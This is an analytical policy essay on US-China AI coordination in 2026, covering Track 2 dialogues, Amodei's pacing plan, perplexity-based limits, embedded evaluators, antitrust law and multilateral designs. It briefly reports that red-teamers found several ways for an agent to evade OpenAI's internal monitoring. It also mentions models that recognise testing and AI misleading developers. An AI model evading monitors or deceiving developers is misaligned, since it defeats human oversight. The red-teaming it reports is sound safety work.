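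The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading scientists, including Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua. They met in England, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai between October 2023 and July 2025. In Beijing they proposed red lines for AI. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own or mislead its developers about such abilities. In Venice they asked governments to set up authorities to detect and respond to AI incidents.

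Some of these ideas later appeared closer to government. The Shanghai AI Laboratory adopted its own red lines in 2025, and Xue Lan, who has taken part in the dialogues, has warned against unsupervised self-improvement. The two governments agreed on an incident channel two years after the Venice meeting.

It is hard to show that the dialogues caused any of this. The Hugging Face attack gave officials a much stronger reason to want an incident channel than a statement by scientists could. Washington had already adopted on its own the position in the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, which people sometimes credit to unofficial talks. The dialogues' most likely effect is that experts had worked out some ideas and knew whom to call by the time officials became interested.

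The Brookings discussion of October 6, 2026, was about how to talk to China, and the speakers China Daily quotes all work at American think tanks. Kyle Chan proposed "selective sharing", starting with limited information about incidents, some of it already public. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wanted engineers to compare how they build sandboxes and how they test models that may recognize they are being tested. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a framework for now because the two countries perceive the risks differently and lack the necessary data. He preferred to discuss standards and principles.

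### The case against more talk

Skeptics say that talks let governments look busy. Experts have met since 2019 and officials since 2024 without agreeing on any limit to AI development, and a government can always cite the next round as a reason to postpone rules at home. Kydd's theory partly supports the skeptics, because a government gives up almost nothing by attending a meeting, so one that planned to cheat would attend too.

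Talks can also help spies. American officials already allege that China sends spies to Track 2 meetings, and Chinese participants may be less free to speak candidly, so Americans could give away more than they learn. Some safety information is also dangerous in itself, because a detailed explanation of how to test a model for hacking ability may also show how to improve that ability.

Talks can be useful even if they don't prove goodwill. Engineers who compare how their sandboxes failed can each build better ones, even if they suspect each other's governments. Starting with public information, as Chan suggests, would limit what either side could steal. Weinel's rule about secrets would also suit AI talks well.

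Preventing talk from replacing action is harder. Each round could be required to produce something outsiders can check, such as a shared definition or joint test results. If several rounds produced nothing, the skeptics would have a good case for ending that dialogue.

### Does hostile language make agreement harder?

Even if both governments wanted an agreement, years of hostile language might have turned the public against it. Lorenzo Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, made a similar complaint about Amodei's September essay in a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026). He cited an unnamed study of how negative descriptions of an adversary affect public support for cooperation.

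He very probably meant Ghosn and Bayram's (2025) experiment in *The cost of dehumanization*. In late 2018 they recruited 1,000 Americans and described a fictional senator who now wanted to cooperate with Iran against ISIS. Some participants read that the senator had previously opposed any cooperation with Iran. Others read that he had called its government an apocalyptic cult and compared an agreement with it to one with the devil.

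When the senator was a Republican, the harsher language reduced average support for cooperation from 2.85 to 2.45 on a four-point scale, and the estimated share of people who strongly supported it fell from 20% to 9%. The share was 13% when a Democratic senator used the same language.

This is only weak evidence against Amodei's essay. Both groups read about a senator who had firmly opposed Iran, so the experiment measured the effect of dehumanizing language, not of criticism. Calling China "authoritarian" or a "grave danger" is closer to criticism. Falcucci also acknowledges that the study covers the public, not political leaders. The study does not show how Chinese officials react to American rhetoric, which may matter more for starting talks. Leaders can also change course after using very harsh words. As Ghosn and Bayram point out, President Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil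 empire" and later signed a missile agreement with it.

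## Can an agreement among American AI companies come first?

A few American companies build most of the models that a US-China limit on AI development would restrict. They are rivals, but they answer to the same government and courts. Some of their leaders want the industry to accept limits at home before Washington and Beijing negotiate any. Such an agreement could give American diplomats tested limits to propose to China. It could also shrink the American lead without getting anything from China in return.

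### What the employees asked for

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance too fast for people to understand or control the results. No company or country wants to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow the whole field on purpose. The signers asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to pace AI development.

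The signers wanted the means to slow down in case that became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The request was modest, which may be why people from competing companies could agree on it, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Some signers added stronger comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist of the startup Thinking Machines, hoped the companies would start designing the tools voluntarily, before the government got involved.

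A chief scientist's signature doesn't commit a company to anything. But Schulman said he signed partly to create common knowledge that coordination might be needed. Senior researchers can now see that their counterparts at other companies share the worry, which makes it easier to raise the subject.

### Amodei's three steps

In September Amodei turned the request into a plan with three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside assessors lasting access like that of employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models, as well as the finished models.
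2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, and take the difficulty of verification seriously.

The steps don't have to happen strictly in this order, but Amodei considers the evaluators essential for checking any promise to slow down. He admits that parts of the second step are legally difficult and need government support.

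Amodei (2026) explained the third step more concretely in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that the United States should seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls" for the chips that China wants. He also applauded the incident channel that the two governments had agreed on in September.

Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well, but he does not propose a halt. In November he proposed a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after developing a much more capable model before using it to improve later frontier models.

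The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that a waiting period of that length would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). These are medians from very wide ranges, and they assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which is generous.

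### OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's reply

On November 30, the day Amodei published his second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick.

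A language model gives each possible next word a probability. Suppose a model gave probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to the two words that actually came next. The geometric mean of these is 1/4, and perplexity is one divided by that, or 4. The model would get the same score by choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and a perfect predictor would score 1, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

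A limit on perplexity has advantages over a cap on compute. Perplexity measures what training achieved, so governments would not have to tighten the limit whenever algorithms became more efficient. Developers can also forecast it fairly well from small training runs, which they can't do for most abilities. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can measure it, so American officials could check most Chinese models after release.

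Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. Such training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text, so a company that had reached the limit could keep improving its agents. It could also make a model slightly worse at predicting the test passages without changing its other abilities.

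These are strong objections to using perplexity alone. Combining it with direct tests of hacking and research ability would make the measure harder to game, but also harder to agree on. Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, so the two companies seem to disagree more about the measure than about the goal. If they need months to agree on a measure, the US and Chinese governments will probably need longer.

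### What the companies have done so far

Anthropic acted first on evaluators. In October it gave employee-like access to six staff of METR, which had helped investigate the July attack on Hugging Face. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company compares them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish.

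In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

Outside access has already uncovered problems. Before these agreements, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that they found several ways for an agent to avoid it. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the tests began. OpenAI has since started monitoring all such runs for its most capable models.

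Anthropic is also the only company to have delayed a major training run as part of a pacing plan. It postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reported the decision on November 30 in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and said no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research.

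Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's model estimates a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks that is slightly too low. The delay is so small because Anthropic's other research continues. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Amodei and Lifland can both be right, since a pause can be substantial for a company and still barely change when dangerous AI arrives. The estimate also covers only part of what Anthropic is doing. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) pointed out that the company is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

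The closest thing to an industry agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and put a committee of independent board members in charge of the results. The signers also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards.

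The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Its four layers do not limit how fast or how far a company may go. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were already taking responsibility, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

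Microsoft and Amazon, which also train their own models, are not among the six signers. Google, Meta and xAI signed, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, responded favorably to Amodei's September plan. But there is no sign that any of the three has admitted evaluators on terms like Anthropic's or delayed a training run for the sake of pacing. For now, American restraint consists mainly of choices made by Anthropic and OpenAI, and each company could reverse its own decisions.

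### Would a pact be legal?

Any company may slow down by itself, but an agreement among competitors to slow down together can raise legal problems. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Lawfare explains that courts usually apply one of two standards. They treat plainly anticompetitive agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal in themselves. They judge most others by the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits for competition against its harm.

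A joint pause may be hard to defend under antitrust law. It would delay better models for customers, so it looks like an agreement among rivals to produce less, which courts have traditionally condemned without weighing any benefits. The companies would answer that they were preventing accidents, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar defense in 1978. A society of engineers had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court replied that only Congress could decide that competition itself was too dangerous. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, also thinks antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause.

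Companies also have to worry about private plaintiffs, who can win three times their losses. Nine days after Amodei's September essay, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit that accuses the four companies of coordinating a slowdown at the expense of paying subscribers. The plaintiffs would have to prove an actual agreement, since companies can legally announce similar plans separately. But even a weak case can make lawyers cautious. Just Security reports that companies' lawyers won't let researchers contact their counterparts elsewhere about security problems because the law is too unclear.

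Some of this caution may be excessive. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have several legal ways to work together on safety. For instance, they can lobby jointly for regulation, because the courts protect that as political speech, and they can ask the Justice Department in advance how it would view a plan. Comparing test methods carries much less legal risk than agreeing not to train larger models before a set date.

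The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for more protection than that, seeking a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed this as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Some critics on the left agree with him. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose another structure for safety talks.

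The suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement among today's leaders could keep smaller companies behind them. But a narrow exemption need not have this effect. Congress could limit it to safety standards, test results and waiting periods, require a government official to attend the meetings, exclude discussion of prices or customers, and let the exemption expire after two years. In May, the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) asked the antitrust agencies for a milder measure, a "safe harbor" for joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity.

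Congress could remove the antitrust obstacle by passing an exemption. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow one in the annual defense bill earlier in 2026, though it is unclear whether it will become law. Alternatively, the government could set the limits itself, because a company that obeys a federal rule is not conspiring with its competitors.

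The three main bills on frontier AI would all move in the second direction. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. None of the bills has passed. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, which is longer than the 6 to 12 months in which Amodei fears a takeover of much of the internet.

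### Methods that someone has already tried

A pact among American companies could help talks with China most by showing which forms of checking work. The companies could answer questions that diplomats can't settle in a meeting, such as whether an evaluator can confirm that a training run has stopped, how much confidential code the evaluator has to see, and which redactions make a report useless. They could also measure how often an evaluator misses something by comparing its findings with a company's own records.

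Both sides could then use the same methods with their own evaluators. Beijing would be unlikely to accept METR as a judge of Chinese laboratories, because METR is an American group that depends on American companies for access. China could train its own evaluators in the same procedures, and each country could ask the other's evaluators to repeat a test.

The main weakness is that Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the evaluators in and can negotiate the terms, so we can learn little from the experiment about a company or government that wants to hide something. A company could also test the evaluators by letting a small internal team try to hide a training run from them, then publish how long the evaluators took to notice. Chinese experts would learn more from that result than from a favorable report.

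### Would Beijing see it as restraint?

If American companies slowed down first, Beijing would have some evidence that calls for a slowdown are not a trick to hold China back. Chinese state media have pointed out that the companies asking for restraint were still buying compute. Delaying a training run would partly address that objection, and evaluators, unlike satellites, could confirm the delay.

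A delay is persuasive only if the company gives something up, and commercial pressure tends to keep that sacrifice small. Basu reports that Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public implied a value above $2 trillion, while OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Investors expect better models in return. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the commercial race. A company that is ahead can propose a slower race without losing its lead. Karpf also asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all.

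Pressure also makes a group hard to hold together. Suppose six companies agree to wait, and each has a 90% chance of keeping its word whatever the others do. The chance that any one company's five rivals will all wait is then 0.9⁵, or 59%. In the assurance game described earlier, restraint made sense only if that chance was at least 67%. If evaluators raised each company's reliability to 97%, the chance would rise to 86%. The numbers are invented, but they show why Amodei's first step matters for his second, and why a single company outside the pact could undo it.

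Even a delay that hurts American companies could send the wrong message if its backers present it as a way to beat China. Amodei told CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China", a remark that Shultz (2026) criticizes in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. In November, Amodei asked for three bills on chips and chip-making equipment alongside his safety law, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. Beijing could easily conclude that American companies were pausing to secure their lead and would speed up again once the controls took effect.

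The companies could reduce this suspicion without giving up their views on chips. They could publish the limits and let any company adopt them, including the seventeen Chinese firms that signed safety commitments in 2024. They could also promise to extend a waiting period if Chinese companies matched it. Restricting the pact to democracies makes sense for sharing chips but not for testing for loss of control, because those tests work the same way in China as in the United States.

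### Companies cannot speak for Washington

American negotiators would have a stronger position if they knew what their own industry would accept. Currently, the companies disagree about which measure to use, Trump rejects a slowdown, and Congress has three competing bills. If the leading companies had already accepted a limit, they would have less reason to lobby against a treaty with the same limit, and officials would have definitions and thresholds to bring to the talks. Officials could also have given "best practices" a specific meaning in the November exchange of views.

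But a company cannot promise anything on behalf of the United States. It cannot change export controls, open a military data center to inspectors or stop an intelligence agency from training its own model. It also cannot bind the next president, and Beijing has seen the United States drop several commitments. A Chinese official offered a company pact would reasonably ask what the US government had agreed to, which today is very little.

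A federal law would be much better for this purpose. It would apply to Microsoft and Amazon as well as the companies that volunteered, it would remove the antitrust problem, and repealing it would take another vote. The pact could still come first as a trial, because legislators would otherwise have to choose thresholds and waiting periods that nobody has tested. But a voluntary pact could make a law look unnecessary, as Sacks's reaction to the accord suggests.

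### How much is lost if China refuses?

A company that slows down alone can lose its customers to American rivals within weeks. If all the leading American companies slow down together, each only has to worry about foreign rivals, and the best Chinese models are several months behind. Americans also get part of the benefit, through better security and fewer accidents at American companies, even if no Chinese company follows.

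This affects the decision whether to show restraint first. In the earlier example, a higher payoff for unilateral restraint halved the trust each side needed. A pact that improved safety at home would also lower the trust needed, although nobody knows by how much.

The obvious objection is that a pause would shrink the American lead. Published Chinese models are about three to seven months behind, and Amodei himself says that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. A three-month pause would cut a five-month lead to two months if Chinese companies kept advancing at full speed, or to three and a half months if they advanced at half speed because they had fewer new American models to learn from. Either way, the United States could not repeat the pause many times.

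People who think the problem needs years of work therefore consider a purely American pact inadequate. Lifland believes that reducing the danger to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would reverse Amodei's emphasis and have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without falling behind.

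Lifland's plan sends a stronger signal than a six-week delay at one company, but it uses up the lead before anyone knows whether Beijing will respond. It also needs a president willing to pause, and Trump is not. Amodei's plan is more achievable but gains less time. The choice between them depends mostly on how much safety work the companies could finish in a few months, and they disagree sharply about this. Amodei thinks the right choices could make the risks "very small", while Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligent system.

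To limit any loss of the American lead, the companies could agree to a fixed 60-day waiting period for the next model only. They could renew it if Chinese developers adopted something similar or the evaluators found problems that needed more time. If China refused, the United States would have lost at most about two months of its lead and learned how a waiting period works.

### The ozone precedent

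American rules and a change of mind at an American company once came before a successful treaty. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, disputed the evidence but promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed they were dangerous. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans.

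Few countries followed. Canada, Sweden and Norway passed similar bans, but the main European producers faced much weaker limits. World production was rising again by the mid-1980s as other uses grew. In the United States, DuPont and other companies campaigned against further rules, and DuPont cut back its search for substitutes.

Two things changed the industry's position. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. American companies also feared that Washington would impose new rules that would not apply to their European competitors. In September 1986 an industry association endorsed international limits, and DuPont soon did the same. A year later, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. DuPont did not announce that it would stop making CFCs until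 March 1988, after the evidence had grown still stronger.

Companies therefore helped, but mainly because they expected regulation. DuPont had little reason to want a treaty while it could sell CFCs freely. Once it faced limits at home, it had reason to want a treaty that would impose them on its competitors too. If Congress restricted American AI developers, they would have the same reason to press Washington for a deal that also covered China. A voluntary pact gives them less reason to do so, because a company that feels disadvantaged can leave. The spray-can ban also shows that those who go first may have few imitators for years. The treaty came nine years after the ban, and many people in the AI debate expect to have less time than that.

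The comparison fails in other ways. CFCs made up only about 2% of DuPont's sales, and the company could hope to earn more from substitutes. Anthropic and OpenAI would be limiting their main product and have no safer substitute to sell. The hardest bargaining over ozone was between the United States and its European allies, and no government expected refrigerants to determine the outcome of a war. China joined the ozone treaty in 1991, after others had written the rules, whereas an AI treaty would be of little use unless China took part from the beginning.

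Governments could also measure the ozone hole, and the public could see it getting worse. The July attack on Hugging Face is the closest AI has come to such a discovery. It helped produce the companies' autumn commitments, but it did little damage, so people who doubt the danger can still dismiss it as one company's mistake.

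## Should an agreement bind two countries or many?

Unlike the ozone treaty, an AI agreement would need China from the start, but it could begin without most other countries. In July 2026, a UN scientific panel estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China had about 15% (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The two governments could therefore restrict most frontier development by themselves. But they depend on other countries for chips, and an AI disaster could hurt people whose governments had no say in the rules.

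### Four designs

An agreement between only the United States and China needs the consent of just two governments, so no third country could block it. In September the two governments made an announcement less than a week after the United States proposed an incident channel, although their promise was vague and therefore easy to make quickly. A two-country agreement would not bind anyone else.

The two governments could also agree first and write down the terms on which others may join, roughly as in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Such an agreement would start about as fast and could eventually include many more countries, but later members would have to accept rules that others wrote.

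A coalition of democracies would agree on its own rules before bargaining with China. This may be slow even among friendly countries, because the Trump administration prefers voluntary arrangements while the European Union has a binding AI law, though it recently postponed the rules for high-risk systems by 16 months. China could keep developing models while the members negotiated.

A UN process would include every member state, but General Assembly resolutions don't oblige countries to limit AI, and the United States and China can each veto a binding resolution in the Security Council. A binding UN agreement would therefore need the consent of both governments, as a bilateral one would, and also the support of many others.

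| Design | Who must agree first | Who could undermine it from outside | Likely speed | Who would see it as legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China only | Two governments | Developers and chip suppliers elsewhere | Weeks or months for a narrow promise | Mainly the two governments |
| US-China core that others join | Two governments | The same, until their countries join | Fast at first, then years | More countries, if they help write later rules |
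| Coalition of democracies | The US and its allies | China above all | Months or years | Its members, but not China |
| UN process | In practice, the US, China and many others | Any major AI power that stays out | Years | Most governments, but not the current American one |

### The UN and China's new organization

One of the UN's two new AI bodies is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members and is chaired by Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. Its first report warned that clear evidence about AI's risks may come too late to act on. The chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicize the panel's work.

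The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, brought together all 193 UN members in Geneva on July 6 and 7. It will meet again in New York in May 2027 but has no mandate after that. The United States voted in February against appointing the scientific panel, and it sent only a working-level delegation to Geneva, where a White House adviser talked mainly about adoption and economic growth.

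Before the Geneva meeting, the organizers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with things like skills and infrastructure) first, while most other groups put safety first. Many governments may therefore care more about getting access to AI than about limiting it, which would affect what they wanted in return for joining an agreement.

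Tanner and colleagues summarize a discussion in which experts doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems. One expert compared the UN to the conductor of an orchestra, coordinating institutions that already exist. This role seems realistic, since the UN can spread information and give smaller countries a voice without writing the first limits.

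China has meanwhile started its own organization, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. The signers include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). In the agreement, they promise to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". It is unclear whether the agreement has taken effect. Some of the experts Tanner and colleagues quote thought WAICO was mostly for show, because it had no Western members, few African ones and no clear commitments.

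WAICO could help Chinese diplomats bring other countries into an agreement later. But Washington would almost certainly refuse to negotiate inside an organization that China founded and hosts. The two governments still differ widely on what global AI governance should look like, as Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* points out.

### The G20 and the AI summits

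The United States chairs the G20, a group of major economies, in 2026. Before the group's technology ministers met in North Carolina on September 1, a White House official said Washington would ask them not to create new bodies to govern AI. Canada signaled that it would argue for balancing innovation with public safety (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*). The administration wanted the world to follow its lead even though its officials were divided over strategy (Curi, 2026, *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*).

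Washington largely got the G20 statement it wanted. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) lists six themes, including intellectual property, workforce training and supply chains, none of which is frontier AI safety. Washington doesn't want an international body for AI like the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators. The same week as the ministerial, the board's head told G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability.

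The G20 leaders meet in Miami on December 14 and 15. Patrick (2026) reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* that Washington had emptied the agenda. The summit may matter for AI mainly because Trump and Xi will be in the same place.

Governments have also signed a series of declarations on AI, some at general AI summits and others on military uses. None is binding.

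| Declaration | Subject | Did the US endorse it? | Did China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Military AI | Yes | Yes |
| US-drafted Political Declaration, 2023 | Military AI | Yes | No |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI safety | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | AI safety and innovation | Yes | No |
| Seoul Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | Military AI | Yes | No |
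| Paris, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | No | Yes |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Military AI | No | No |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI's benefits and access to them | Yes | Yes |

The United States and China both endorsed only three of the eight, all very general. The military talks have lost support. In A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

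The Trump administration endorsed the New Delhi declaration after staying out of the Paris statement, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. But the declaration was easy to endorse. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* notes that China endorsed it even though hardly any Chinese participants attended, partly because the summit overlapped with Chinese New Year.

### Kratsios's objection

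The White House accepts talks with China but opposes global governance of AI. After the September summit, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan reports that Kratsios also rejected any "globalist scheme of control".

Kratsios had given his reasons in New Delhi in February. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI could not lead to a better future under "bureaucracies and centralised control". He also complained that too many international forums, such as the UN dialogue, "maintain a general atmosphere of fear", and he warned against repeating the experience of nuclear power (Kratsios, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He did accept some rules, calling regulatory and other frameworks a "necessity" and saying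 the administration was working with Congress on a national one.

Other American officials and analysts have added to the case. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, wants governments to see AI mainly as an opportunity, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) consider Beijing's UN diplomacy a threat to American leadership.

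There are good reasons to doubt that a world regulator would work well. The regulator could take years to change a rule that AI companies had made obsolete in months. Some governments would want "safety" rules that helped them censor their citizens. A bad international rule is also harder to repeal than a national one.

The nuclear comparison is weaker. Fear did slow the growth of nuclear power, but national regulators, high construction costs and voters caused most of the slowdown. The IAEA doesn't license reactors, and it has promoted civilian nuclear power since 1957. Much of the fear came from the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. A serious AI accident could turn the public against AI in the same way, so an agreement that prevented one would serve Kratsios's own aim.

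His worry about drift is harder to dismiss, because a modest agreement can acquire a staff, inspectors and new powers that its founders never intended. Founders can guard against this by requiring their consent to any amendment. The 1963 test ban did so for its three original members, which gave the United States a veto. An AI agreement could give Washington and Beijing the same right.

### The case against a club of democracies

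The best-known plan for a coalition, from Amodei's June essay, would have democracies share chips with each other and deny them to adversaries. Jordan Ryan of the Toda Peace Institute, a research organization in Tokyo, agrees with Amodei about the danger and the need for binding tests, but in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) he objects to the international half of the plan.

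Ryan's main point is that the risks would cross the coalition's borders. A pathogen designed with a model's help would infect people regardless of their governments' alliances. An agreement therefore needs verification wherever the risks are, including in China. It also needs legitimacy, which he thinks countries will grant only if they helped shape the rules. Many developing countries are among the most exposed because they have weak hospitals and poorly defended computer networks, yet Amodei's essay mentions them only as possible recipients of benefits.

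Ryan acknowledges that universal agreements can fail. In 2001, after a decade of negotiations, the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the treaty that bans biological weapons. He takes this as a reason to start designing AI verification early. He would begin with a General Assembly process on verification. Eventually, a broad international body of the kind Kratsios rejects would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

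Supporters of the coalition would answer that other countries could join later. Members would keep authority over their own affairs, and they could agree on compatible safety tests much sooner than 193 governments could. A universal body would have to include governments that use AI for repression, and Amodei considers such repression one of the main dangers.

The answer is convincing for common testing standards, which democracies can adopt without China. It doesn't solve verification, because the coalition could not send inspectors into Chinese data centers and Beijing is unlikely to accept the coalition's political conditions for joining.

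The coalition Washington is building, Pax Silica, is meant to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths and has little to do with safety. The State Department launched it in December 2025, and it had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026. Its declaration is nonbinding, and several experts in Tanner and colleagues' summary wondered what it offers, since it has no public roadmap. Its members include the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan, which are not democracies. Kazakhstan joined in June and signed China's WAICO agreement three weeks later, so at least one country saw no need to choose between them.

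Members also worry about depending on the United States. *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands* (Seth, 2026) reports that Indian officials sought and received a promise of continued access to American AI after Washington restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models in June. Other governments wanted similar reassurance. A coalition whose leader can cut off its partners without warning will have trouble persuading them that the rules protect everyone.

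### What the chip suppliers can do

A few countries besides the United States and China could make an agreement much easier or harder to enforce. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea dominate key steps in making AI chips, and Japan supplies essential chemicals and equipment. If these countries reported their sales to a common registry, a government outside the agreement would struggle to build a large cluster in secret.

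The Netherlands and Japan have limited leverage over Washington and Beijing. Many of their chip-making machines contain American parts, which gives Washington a legal basis for controlling their sale. Under American pressure, the Dutch and Japanese governments restricted exports of this equipment to China in 2023. Beijing can also retaliate against them. In October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, Beijing blocked exports of Nexperia's chips from its factories in China. Carmakers warned of shortages, and the Dutch government suspended the order giving it control a month later.

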